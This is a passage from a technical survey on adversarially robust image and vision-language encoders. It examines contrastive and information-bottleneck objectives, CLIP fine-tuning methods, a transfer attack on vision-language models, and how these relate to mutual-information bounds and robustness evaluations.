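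With τ = 0.5 and a bound of 1.5 nats, the average similarity between clean and perturbed vectors is at least 0.75, and the average distance is at most 0.71. If C is 10, an attack could still add up to 7.1 nats to the loss, so the guarantee is useless. Keeping the increase below 2.3 nats would require an average similarity of about 0.97.

The derivation also gives a second ceiling. Average similarity can't exceed 1, so under the same condition on the negatives, log K − L can't exceed 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, these losses can therefore be used to certify at most 2 nats of mutual information, however much the encoder retains. The log K ceiling for 256 candidates is 5.55 nats.

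Neither theorem involves mutual information. Liu and colleagues' result uses log K − L to guarantee that two vectors are close, and this works only because the critic is a cosine similarity. A critic that could learn any relation between the vectors could reach the same value even if they were far apart.

### Generalisation and the number of negatives

Both theorems, like the mutual information bound, also need the contrastive loss on fresh data. Generalisation bounds limit how much higher that loss can be than the loss on the training set. An earlier bound for adversarial contrastive training, by Zou and Liu in 2023, grew in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of negatives and n the number of training examples. *Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, by Wen, Li and colleagues, reduced the dependence on k to log k.

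They assume that the loss is bounded, that representations have limited length, and that neither the loss nor the critic's score changes too fast. As in Tran and colleagues' theorem, positive pairs come from the same class. The proof replaces the infinite set of allowed perturbations with M representative ones, chosen so that every other perturbation is close to one of them. It then measures how well the possible encoders could fit random noise on the resulting nkM combinations. The bound on the gap grows like

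$$\frac{\log(nkM)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The logarithm of k comes from counting combinations and has nothing to do with the log K in the mutual information bound.

For images, the improvement in k hardly matters, because log M grows in proportion to the number of input values, d. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so d/√n is about 14 before constants. Going from one negative to 255 adds only 0.025 on the same scale. The bound is too large to be useful for an actual encoder, and measuring the loss on held-out images is a better check.

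Wen and colleagues also prove a faster rate, 1/n, for the case where the adversarial training loss is zero. InfoNCE can approach zero but never reach it while the scores are bounded, so it doesn't meet this condition. In their experiments, reducing the number of input values narrowed the gap between training and test performance, which supports the role of dimension. They didn't vary the number of negatives.

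### Information or invariance?

An encoder is invariant to an attack if it gives clean and perturbed images the same representation. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, because an encoder that gives every image the same vector is invariant but useless. The negatives in the contrastive loss rule this out by requiring different images to stay distinguishable, so the encoder has to keep some information about each image.

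The gain in robustness seems to come from invariance to perturbations. ACL's clean and adversarial versions share nearly all their weights and both minimise InfoNCE, but only the one trained to match perturbed views resists attacks. RoCL does about as well when its perturbations maximise squared distance instead of the contrastive loss. DynACL's results also fit this explanation. Late in training, the two views of an image are nearly the same before the attack, so most of what the encoder still has to learn is to ignore the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues motivate ACL by the need for consistent features and don't appeal to mutual information.

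Other methods do not use the bound. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) lists one that applies adversarial training to BYOL, which has no negatives and so no InfoNCE bound. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which keeping the information is not enough for robustness. Their network compresses and reconstructs its input almost perfectly, even under attack, but a classifier that uses the reconstructions has a high loss on perturbed images because it is sensitive to the tiny errors that remain.

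The most direct test would change only the critic, which none of these comparisons does. Chen and colleagues' 2019 method passes clean and perturbed representations through two separate small networks before comparing them, so it can reward an encoder for keeping information even if the attack moves the vectors far. RoCL and its successors pass both vectors through the same projector and compare them by cosine similarity, which penalises that movement. Training one encoder with each critic on the same perturbations, and testing both with AutoAttack, would show how much robustness remains when the loss rewards only preserved information.

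## How are contrastive losses used to make image-text models robust?

The methods in the previous section match each image with a perturbed copy of itself. Image-text models match images with text, so researchers can instead fine-tune the image encoder to match perturbed images with the right class name or caption. On datasets not used in training, captions have usually worked better than class names, and what the candidate texts describe has mattered more than how many there are. Most of these methods use a loss that bounds mutual information, but their developers don't measure the mutual information itself.

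### CLIP as a classifier

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained both on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. In a batch of K pairs, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, write the loss as

$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\Big].$$

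The first term is the InfoNCE loss for picking the right caption for an image, and the second is the loss for picking the right image for a caption. OpenAI used batches of around 32,000 pairs, which capped the bound at about 10.4 nats.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a description of each of M classes, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the description most similar to the image. If t_m is the description of class m, its probability is

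$$q(m\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{s(x,t_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} e^{s(x,t_l)/\tau}}.$$

This is the softmax from the first half of the training loss, with a fixed list of classes in place of the captions in the batch. The constant in the bound therefore becomes log M, as for any classifier with equally common classes. It is 6.91 nats for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 2.30 nats for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A new list defines a new task without changing the encoder, so CLIP can classify images from datasets it was not trained on, which is known as zero-shot classification.

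Small differences in similarity determine CLIP's prediction. Cui, Guan and colleagues (*AGFT*, 2026) found that a clean image's similarity to the best-matching class averages 0.292, compared with 0.217 across all classes. CLIP's temperature is 0.01, so a lead of 0.03 makes one class 20 times as likely as another. An attacker who shifts the similarities by a few hundredths can change the prediction. Across 14 datasets, Xing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 62.0% on clean images and 0.05% under AutoAttack with a budget of just 1/255.

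### Three ways to fine-tune the image encoder

The three main methods keep the text encoder fixed and fine-tune the image encoder g by adversarial training, each with a different loss.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the cross-entropy over class descriptions:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log q(y\,|\,x+\delta)\Big].$$

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses no text. The attack moves the image's vector away from the one that the original encoder g₀ gives the clean image, and training moves it back:

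$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|^2\Big].$$

Xing and colleagues' method, AdvFLYP, returns to the loss that CLIP was pretrained with. It perturbs a whole batch of web images to raise that loss against their captions, then updates the encoder to lower it:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\dots,\|\delta_K\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{K}\big)\Big].$$

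The first half of the loss compares each image with a fixed set of texts, so the perturbations interact only through the second half, which compares each caption with all the images.

Xing and colleagues compared the methods on the same CLIP model, a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. They trained TeCoA and FARE on 1.2 million ImageNet images and AdvFLYP on one million image-text pairs from the web, in batches of 256. All the training attacks took two steps with a budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 14 datasets that none of the methods used for training.

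| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

The method in the last row adds two penalties. The first keeps the vectors of perturbed images close to those of the clean images and to those from the original encoder, and mainly helps clean accuracy. The second does the same for the softmax probabilities and mainly helps robustness. Training the text encoder as well lowered accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 37.7% to 33.9%.

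AdvFLYP makes the encoder more invariant to attacks, although its main loss never compares a perturbed image with its clean version. In the original CLIP, attacks turned an image's vector by 34 degrees on average. After training with AdvFLYP, the angle was 7 degrees, and with the penalties it was 6.

FARE's robustness is poor in this comparison but not in others. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen also trained on ImageNet in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained every method on COCO, a smaller set of captioned photographs with 80 object categories. Both groups trained with ten attack steps and a budget of 4/255. The table gives average clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack or part of it.

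| Study | Training images | Test budget | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 1/255 | 51.4 / 32.2 | 59.5 / 21.0 |
| Waseda and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 43.3 / 21.8 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | COCO | 4/255 | 40.4 / 16.5 | 58.3 / 21.6 |

The strength of the training attack may explain part of the reversal. When fine-tuning begins, the encoder is identical to the original, so FARE's loss and its gradient are both zero on an unperturbed image. PGD can avoid the zero gradient by starting from a random point, but two steps may be too few to find a damaging perturbation. COCO also puts TeCoA at a disadvantage, because 80 category names describe little of what its crowded photographs show.

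Robust encoders can also protect larger systems. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP's image encoder. Wang and colleagues replaced that encoder without retraining the rest of LLaVA and attacked each version with a budget of 2/255. On a measure of agreement with human captions, LLaVA under attack scored 5.9 with its original encoder, 26.6 with TeCoA's and 39.2 with FARE's. The original system scored 102.4 on clean images.

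### Does the number or the content of the candidates matter?

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its loss, its texts and its images. Xing and colleagues changed these in stages, testing each version on the 14 datasets with AutoAttack at 1/255. TeCoA's loss with a penalty on the probabilities gave 33.9% robust accuracy. Replacing it with the contrastive loss, but keeping ImageNet and its class names, gave 33.3%. Replacing the class names with captions that a vision-language model wrote for the same images raised this to 36.9%, and switching to web images and their own text gave 37.7%. The last two versions also had the penalty on the vectors, but that adds only about 0.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the text.

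Using class names as text slightly limits the bound that the contrastive loss can reach. If the classes are equally common, an image in a batch of 256 has a 22% chance of sharing its class, and so its description, with at least one other image. No critic can tell identical texts apart, so the image-to-text loss cannot fall below about 0.17 nats. The best possible bound is then 5.38 nats, although the images could carry 6.91 nats of information about their labels.

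Captions have a lower ceiling than the full list of classes, but they reward the encoder for capturing more kinds of information. Distinguishing a dog on a beach from a dog on a sofa doesn't reduce the loss when the encoder is trained on class names, but it does when both pictures are in a batch with captions. The drawback is lower robust accuracy on ImageNet itself, which fell from 37.2% with class names to 34.3% with captions and 29.5% with web data.

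Waseda and colleagues found the same pattern when they added different text losses to FARE. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, average accuracy on 16 unseen datasets was 23.3% with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and 25.8% with generated captions in batches of 128. The encoder trained with captions transferred better even though its loss had about an eighth as many candidates and a ceiling of 4.85 nats instead of 6.91. On ImageNet, class names again did better, with 26.9% accuracy against 19.6% for captions.

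On a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, the caption method had lower robust accuracy than FARE (24.7% compared with 25.5%), but only because of one dataset, PCAM. On this set of medical images in two classes, FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack, probably because it gave every image the same label. Without PCAM, the caption method leads by 24.3% to 23.5%.

It is less clear which words in a caption help. Waseda and colleagues credit adjectives and adverbs, because removing them lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%. But captions reduced to nouns alone, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Removing the nouns lowered the average to 23.2% but raised accuracy on a dataset of textures from 14.6% to 20.8%, which makes sense because that dataset's class names are mostly adjectives.

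A larger batch doesn't reliably help either. AdvFLYP did poorly with batches smaller than 256, but increasing the batch size to 512 or 1,024 reduced robustness while improving clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues suggest that larger batches are harder to attack jointly, so the training examples become too easy.

Wang and colleagues compared using one negative with using all of them. Their method combines FARE's loss with a triplet loss, which requires a perturbed image to be more similar, by a set margin, to its own caption than to one negative, the most similar of the other 63 captions in the batch. At a budget of 2/255, this gave 38.9% average accuracy on 11 datasets. InfoNCE, which uses all 63 negatives, gave 35.2%, less than the 37.7% from FARE's loss alone. For LLaVA's captions, however, InfoNCE scored 41.2, almost as high as the triplet loss (41.5) and higher than FARE's loss alone (39.2).

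When the negative was the least similar caption, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that such a negative is too easy, so the text loss soon reaches zero and training stops. This can't be the whole explanation if FARE's loss was still in use, because that loss gives 37.7% accuracy on its own.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, instead vary the descriptions of each class. They perturbed pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The attack lowered this similarity for every image, but it lowered the similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model for only 64.8% of the images. Their method, SAFT, therefore attacks and trains on the average similarity to five descriptions per class.

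The average of an image's cosine similarities to several descriptions equals the dot product of the image's unit vector with the average of the text unit vectors, so each class still has a single target. An attack can lower the average without lowering every similarity in it, though the averaged target may depend less on one choice of words. After training on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAFT reached 35.4% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 on 15 unseen datasets, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method. Under AutoAttack the lead was smaller, 30.1% to 28.9%. Using more than five descriptions didn't improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

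### Soft targets and confidence

TeCoA's loss treats "wolf" and "teapot" as equally wrong for a picture of a husky. Cui and colleagues' method, AGFT, uses a soft target, the probabilities p(m|x) that the original CLIP gives the clean image. The attack raises the following loss and training lowers it:

$$-\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(m\,|\,x)\,\log q(m\,|\,x+\delta).$$

AGFT averaged 61.4% clean accuracy and 42.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 across 15 datasets, including the ImageNet data used in training. TeCoA averaged 56.9% and 37.0%. Both methods use the same 1,000 class descriptions, so the number and content of the descriptions can't explain the gain.

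A soft target also changes what the loss bounds. If we treat the target as a label drawn at random from CLIP's prediction, the entropy of that label minus the loss is a lower bound on information about CLIP's answer, not about the true label. If CLIP gives a picture a 60% chance of being a husky and a 40% chance of being a wolf, the loss on that picture can't fall below 0.67 nats, however good the encoder is. The encoder with the highest lower bound on information about the training labels therefore doesn't always transfer best.

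Cui and colleagues also soften CLIP's probabilities before using them as the target. AGFT multiplies the similarities by 72 to compute the target but by 180 to compute the model's own prediction. To match the target, the encoder must shrink the differences between similarities to 72/180, or 0.4, of their original size. Measurements on clean images fit this well, with the gap between the best similarity and the mean falling from 0.075 to 0.029, a ratio of 0.39.

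AGFT beat the strongest earlier method by 3.1 points under a 20-step PGD attack but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. Results for two implementations of the same method can differ by far more. TGA-ZSR adds a term to TeCoA that keeps the model's attention on the parts of the image relevant to the text. Cui and colleagues measured its accuracy at 40.8% under PGD and 39.9% under AutoAttack. Xing and colleagues trained it on the same dataset with the same type of encoder, but measured 37.9% under PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack. Their version may have had masked gradients or a fault in its evaluation.

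An adversarial attack can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that CLIP's predictions are often less uncertain for perturbed images than for clean ones. They argue that the softmax hides part of the problem, because its output stays the same when a constant is added to every score.

The UCAT method turns each similarity s into an amount of evidence, exp((s+1)/0.07). If an attack raises every similarity by 0.05, the softmax probabilities stay the same but the total evidence roughly doubles. UCAT adds a penalty to TeCoA's loss when the evidence for a perturbed image differs from the evidence for the clean one, either in total or in how it is divided among the classes.

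On 16 datasets, including the TinyImageNet data used in training, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 43.8% to 54.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 28.7% to 30.6%. Penalising differences in the softmax probabilities alone gave 45.0% and 29.1%. In a separate test at 2/255, UCAT was also better calibrated than earlier methods, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Most of the benefit is therefore in clean accuracy and calibration rather than robustness.

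### An attack that estimates mutual information

None of these defences estimates mutual information, but some of their losses bound it. The contrastive losses used by Xing's and Waseda's groups bound the information that images and captions share, as long as new negatives are drawn after the attack. The cross-entropy losses in TeCoA, AGFT and UCAT bound information about a label. FARE's squared distance, Wang and colleagues' triplet loss and SAFT's average similarity don't bound mutual information.

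*On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) uses an estimate in an attack on a system that combines an image encoder with a language model. The attacker has no access to this system, so they perturb images using a public CLIP model and rely on the perturbations to transfer.

Such systems contain an adapter that converts image vectors into a form the language model can use. Li and colleagues imitate the unknown adapter with a matrix A that projects CLIP's 768-dimensional vectors to 676 dimensions. They train A to maximise a Donsker-Varadhan estimate, the kind used by MINE, of the mutual information between projected images and captions. With A fixed, the attack looks for the perturbation that minimises

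$$\cos\big(A^\top g(x+\delta),\,A^\top t\big)+\lambda R(x+\delta),$$

where t is the vector of the correct caption. The term R penalises the strongest patterns of variation between image patches inside the encoder, which the researchers consider the most useful for recognising the image.

Mutual information thus shapes the projection, while the attack lowers a cosine similarity. The critic in the mutual information estimate is another cosine similarity, between −1 and 1, so the Donsker-Varadhan value can't exceed 2 nats. As printed, the training formula averages the negatives' scores before taking the exponential, so the logarithm cancels the exponential. The result is at least as large as the correct expression and can exceed the true mutual information.

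The attack was still effective. Li and colleagues tested it on seven systems with a budget of 16/255, much larger than the budgets used to test the defences. GPT-4o rated how well each system's captions agreed with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 76.7 on clean images to 51.0 under the strongest earlier attack and 32.3 under the new one. Accuracy in answering questions about the images fell from 72.0% to 56.0% under the earlier attack and 49.4% under the new one.

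These figures combine the effects of the projection, the term R and image alterations borrowed from an earlier attack, so they don't show how much the mutual information estimate contributed. Li and colleagues also drew the 1,000 test images from the same part of COCO they used to train the projection, so an attacker with new images might do less well.

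## Should a robust representation keep or discard information about its input?

A robust encoder has to keep some information under attack, and contrastive training rewards it for keeping more. The information bottleneck, an older idea, does nearly the opposite by penalising an encoder for keeping anything about its input beyond what predicts the label. Researchers have reported robust networks from both approaches, but most of the bottleneck's apparent robustness has disappeared under strong attacks. Later methods withstand such attacks, but they also use adversarial training, and their information terms add little robustness beyond what that training provides.

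### The bottleneck objective

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. For an input X, its label Y and a representation Z, the objective is

$$\min_Z\ -I(Z;Y)+\beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The label term I(Z;Y) rewards the encoder for information about the label. The compression term I(X;Z) penalises all information about the input, and β sets the balance between the two.

The conflict with the worst-case theorem is smaller than it looks. A representation that keeps only a ten-way label carries up to 2.30 nats, and the sharper form of the theorem requires 1.76 nats under attack for 90% robust accuracy. An encoder could therefore discard everything except the label and still meet the requirement. The disagreement is over whether to keep the rest of the information in an image, which may amount to thousands of nats.

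Training raises the label term, so it needs a lower bound. The cross-entropy of a classifier q(y|z) gives one, as described earlier, and InfoNCE could give another. Training lowers the compression term, so that term needs an upper bound. The variational information bottleneck, or VIB, which Alemi and colleagues published in 2017, uses

$$I(X;Z)\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(z|x)}{q(z)}\Big],$$

where q(z) is any reference distribution. The excess is D(p(z)‖q(z)), which is never negative. The designer knows p(z|x) because the encoder adds Gaussian noise of a chosen size to its output. InfoNCE would be the wrong tool for this term, because it is a lower bound.

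### The conditional entropy bottleneck and CatGen

The two terms overlap. Z depends on the label only through X, so I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y), and the objective penalises the same label information that it rewards. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises only the remainder:

$$\min_Z\ I(X;Z|Y)-\gamma\, I(Y;Z).$$

This is the ordinary bottleneck with different weights, but it allows a tighter upper bound because the reference distribution q(z|y) can differ between labels. Fischer writes γ as e^ρ, so a lower ρ means stronger compression. The ideal representation has I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), which Fischer calls the minimum necessary information.

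The method, CEB for short, is simple in practice. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, add Gaussian noise with variance 1 to each coordinate of g(x) and learn a centre μ_y for each class. The upper bound then becomes

$$I(X;Z|Y)\le \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g(X)-\mu_Y\|^2.$$

If every image's vector lies at distance 1 from its class centre, the noisy representation carries at most 0.5 nats of information about the image beyond its label. But Fischer and Alemi turn off the noise at test time, so this limit doesn't apply to the vectors the classifier receives then.

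Fischer hypothesizes that compression improves robustness because a compressed representation gives little weight to weakly predictive features, so an attacker has to change them a lot. But compression on clean data can't guarantee robustness. If an ordinary network classifies every clean image correctly and its representation is only the predicted label, that representation has exactly the minimum necessary information, yet PGD may still change every prediction. An encoder that returns its input unchanged keeps all the information, and a robust classifier can still be built on top of it if one exists.

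CatGen is the contrastive form of CEB. It replaces the classifier with a choice among the K labels in a training batch:

$$c(y_i\,|\,z)=\frac{q(z|y_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}q(z|y_k)}.$$

This is the InfoNCE softmax with log q(z|y) as the critic, so adding log K to the average of log c gives the InfoNCE bound on I(Y;Z). The log K ceiling matters little here. With ten equally common labels and Fischer's batches of 250, each label appears about 25 times. A critic that separates the classes perfectly has a loss of about 3.24 nats, so the bound is log 250 − 3.24, or 2.28 nats, close to the maximum possible 2.30.

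On CIFAR-10, Fischer's best CatGen model reached 97.51% clean accuracy without adversarial training. Under a 7-step PGD attack, it was more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at most perturbation sizes, though not between 2 and 7 colour levels. Fischer and Alemi then trained 25 CEB networks with different values of ρ. The eight with the strongest compression did no better than guessing. The others came close to an ordinary network's clean accuracy of 94.4%, and many were more accurate than the network of Mądry and colleagues under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the perturbation size that network was trained to resist. Robustness generally increased with compression.

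These results were open to doubt because the ordinary network in the same study kept 8% accuracy under this attack, while networks without a defence normally keep almost none. The results also depended on removing batch normalisation. CEB networks of the same size that used it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy.

Fischer had argued that the gradients were not masked, because attacks computed on other models did less damage than attacks computed on the model itself. Athalye and colleagues proposed this comparison as one check for masked gradients, but passing it doesn't prove that the gradients aren't masked, since both kinds of attack may be too weak.

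### The 2021 re-evaluation

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested VIB and CEB with stronger attacks. Its co-authors included Alemi, who had helped develop both methods.

On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier should be more than 10% accurate. The first sign of a problem was that VIB models exceeded 10% under a one-step attack, which means that their gradients did not lead to the strongest perturbations. When the researchers then ran 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2 and increased the number of random restarts, accuracy fell to zero.

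On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks appeared to keep more accuracy under a single run of 20-step PGD than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their network. The researchers therefore switched to stronger attacks, using two versions of PGD from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps and five restarts, and a third attack that targets each wrong label in turn. The undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero. The accuracy of CEB networks varied greatly with the random seed, and the best kept 15.8%. The network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack.

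Plots of the best CEB network's loss around a test image showed large flat regions, where gradients are almost useless for guiding an attack. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models, and that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. They called their results inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help at all. Some CEB networks were clearly more robust than the undefended ones, but they couldn't explain the variation between random seeds, and part of it may come from attacks that still failed.

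They also built a toy problem in which a bottleneck ought to help. One feature ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. A second feature ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the label 90% of the time. The first feature is sufficient and hard to attack, so the ideal encoder would use only that one. The trained VIB classifier used both, and shifting the second feature by 1 was enough to cause errors.

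Fischer and Alemi also tested two CIFAR-10 models on ordinary corruptions such as changes in brightness. These tests don't use gradients, so masking can't affect the results. The model with strong compression had an error of 52.0, compared with 61.2 for the model with weak compression, on a scale where lower is better. However, the models' training had included some of the same changes, and resistance to accidental damage is a weaker property than resistance to an attacker.

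### Later claims

According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues recommends that evaluators use varied attacks, design some for the specific defence, and verify that the attacks have converged. Adversarially trained models still need these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with certain batch sizes and learning rates.

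Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, fall short of this standard, although their main contribution is a new lower bound on mutual information. They train a critic to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. If its binary cross-entropy is L, then

$$I(X;Y)\ge \Xi(\log 2-L),\qquad \Xi^{-1}(t)=\log 2-\tfrac12\big[\log(1+e^{-t})+e^{-t}\log(1+e^{t})\big].$$

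The bound has no log K ceiling. When the representation exactly copies one of eight symbols, the best critic has a loss of 0.196 and the bound equals the true value of 2.08 nats, while InfoNCE with two candidates reaches only 0.61 nats. At high values the bound is very sensitive to the loss, since certifying 10 nats requires a loss of at most 0.00025.

Dorent and colleagues used this bound for the label term of a bottleneck on MNIST. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, they report accuracy under attack of 91.4% and 86.1% in two sets of results, compared with 3.5% and 4.2% for VIB. But the attack took a single gradient step, and VIB models on MNIST had already appeared robust to one-step attacks when PGD with restarts could reduce their accuracy to zero. Without at least a test against PGD with restarts, the figures provide little evidence of robustness. It is also unclear why a better bound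 would help, because the label term can't exceed 2.30 nats and a contrastive bound can already come close to that.

In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) train a small network to imitate two larger teacher networks, one trained adversarially and one trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, their best version reached 51.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.81% for an earlier method that used only the adversarially trained teacher. Accuracy on clean images was 84.02%, up from 83.25% with the earlier method.

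These figures are credible but are poor evidence for the bottleneck. The training puts 90% of its classification weight on adversarial examples. It replaces the compression term with a penalty on the squared difference between the small network's features and its teachers'. Matching a teacher's features gives the small network whatever information the teacher has, and no term in the loss limits that amount.

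### Natural and adversarial information

Perhaps the encoder should keep one kind of information and discard another. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, distinguish what a network's output Z reveals about the clean image X from what it reveals about the perturbation δ. They call these natural and adversarial mutual information, and approximate the total as their sum:

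$$I(X+\delta;Z)\approx I(X;Z)+I(\delta;Z).$$

NAMID adds a term to adversarial training that raises the mutual information between the model's output and the natural pattern in an attacked image, and lowers the mutual information between the output and the adversarial pattern. It uses two estimation networks, one trained to maximise the score of clean images minus that of attacked ones, and the other trained to do the reverse. This training makes the networks better at detecting attacks, but their outputs are no longer estimates of mutual information.

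The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.39 | 42.38 | 39.01 |
| The same, maximising ordinary information | 80.32 | 40.76 | 36.05 |
| The same, with NAMID | 83.41 | 44.79 | 39.26 |
| TRADES | 80.70 | 46.29 | 42.71 |
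| TRADES with NAMID | 80.67 | 47.53 | 43.39 |
| MART | 78.21 | 50.23 | 43.96 |
| MART with NAMID | 78.38 | 51.69 | 44.42 |

NAMID's gains under AutoAttack are 0.25, 0.68 and 0.46 points, all smaller than the standard deviation of its results. Zhu, Zhang and Evans had proposed maximising the information between attacked images and their outputs when training without labels. When Zhou and colleagues added this to training with labels, it lowered robust accuracy by three points (second row).

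The sum is also a poor approximation. For a network without randomness, the exact formula is

$$I(X+\delta;Z)=I(X;Z)+I(\delta;Z)-I(X;\delta;Z),$$

where the last term equals I(δ;Z) − I(δ;Z|X). Zhou and colleagues argue that this term is small because each prediction is either right, and follows the image, or wrong, and follows the perturbation. But an attack computes δ from the image. If it has no random component, δ adds nothing once X is known, so I(δ;Z|X) is zero and the last term equals I(δ;Z). The adversarial information cancels completely, leaving I(X+δ;Z) = I(X;Z).

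The attack that always swaps two equally common labels succeeds every time, but it leaves the output with 0.69 nats of information about the clean image, so natural information stays at its maximum. The output also carries 0.69 nats about the perturbation, because it reveals which way the attacker pushed. These are the same information, so the total is 0.69 nats, but the approximation counts it twice and gives 1.39.

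### MIMIR

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, pursue the same separation without labels. Their method trains a vision transformer as follows:

1. Perturb an image to increase the error with which the network reconstructs it.
2. Hide 75% of the image's patches and encode the rest.
3. Have a decoder reconstruct the clean image from the encoding z.
4. Update the network to reduce the reconstruction error plus a small penalty on I(x+δ;z).

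Afterwards they discard the decoder, add a classification layer and train the whole network adversarially with labels.

With this preparation, adversarial training of a small transformer on CIFAR-10 gave 53.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.17% when training started from random weights. The prepared network had 800 extra epochs of training, although each took less computation than an ordinary epoch. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, a larger transformer reached 54.28%, four percentage points above the best earlier result for the same architecture under the same fine-tuning.

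The information penalty accounts for less than half of the gain. On CIFAR-10, an even smaller transformer pretrained on clean images had 42.31% accuracy under PGD. Pretraining it to reconstruct clean images from perturbed ones raised this to 46.28%, and adding the penalty raised it to 47.60%. On ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.90% to 38.16% when fine-tuning used two-step attacks.

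The penalty is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, with a weight of 0.00001. This is a different measure of dependence from mutual information, and it isn't an upper bound on it either. Xu, Yu and colleagues also tried an attack that adds this term to the classification loss, and accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower than under PGD. With such a small weight, the two attacks were probably almost the same.

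The network also needs adversarial fine-tuning to be robust. After five epochs of fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images, it had 93.22% accuracy on clean images but only 0.55% under PGD attack. Fine-tuning changed the encoder's weights, so this result doesn't show whether the encoder was robust beforehand. A linear probe on the frozen encoder would test that.

*InfoAT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the opposite objective, again with adversarial training. It rewards information about perturbed inputs and penalises information about clean inputs whose predictions the attack changes. The motivation is a finding that images with high information need smaller perturbations to fool a network. But the paper measures the information in a single image by the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. This entropy is high when the network is unsure, so the finding may mean only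 that images near a decision boundary are easier to attack. In practice, the penalty multiplies this entropy by the squared distance between the clean and attacked probabilities, so it also trains the network to give both images the same output.

### Can an encoder keep x and discard δ?

MIMIR's theory assumes that x and δ are independent, and then splits the penalty into two parts:

$$I(x+\delta;z)=I(x;z)+I(\delta;z).$$

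The argument is that reconstruction keeps the first part high, so the penalty must reduce the second. Xu, Yu and colleagues defend the assumption for universal perturbations, which apply one δ to many images, but their own training computes a new δ for each image. The random starting point makes δ less dependent on the image, but not independent of it.

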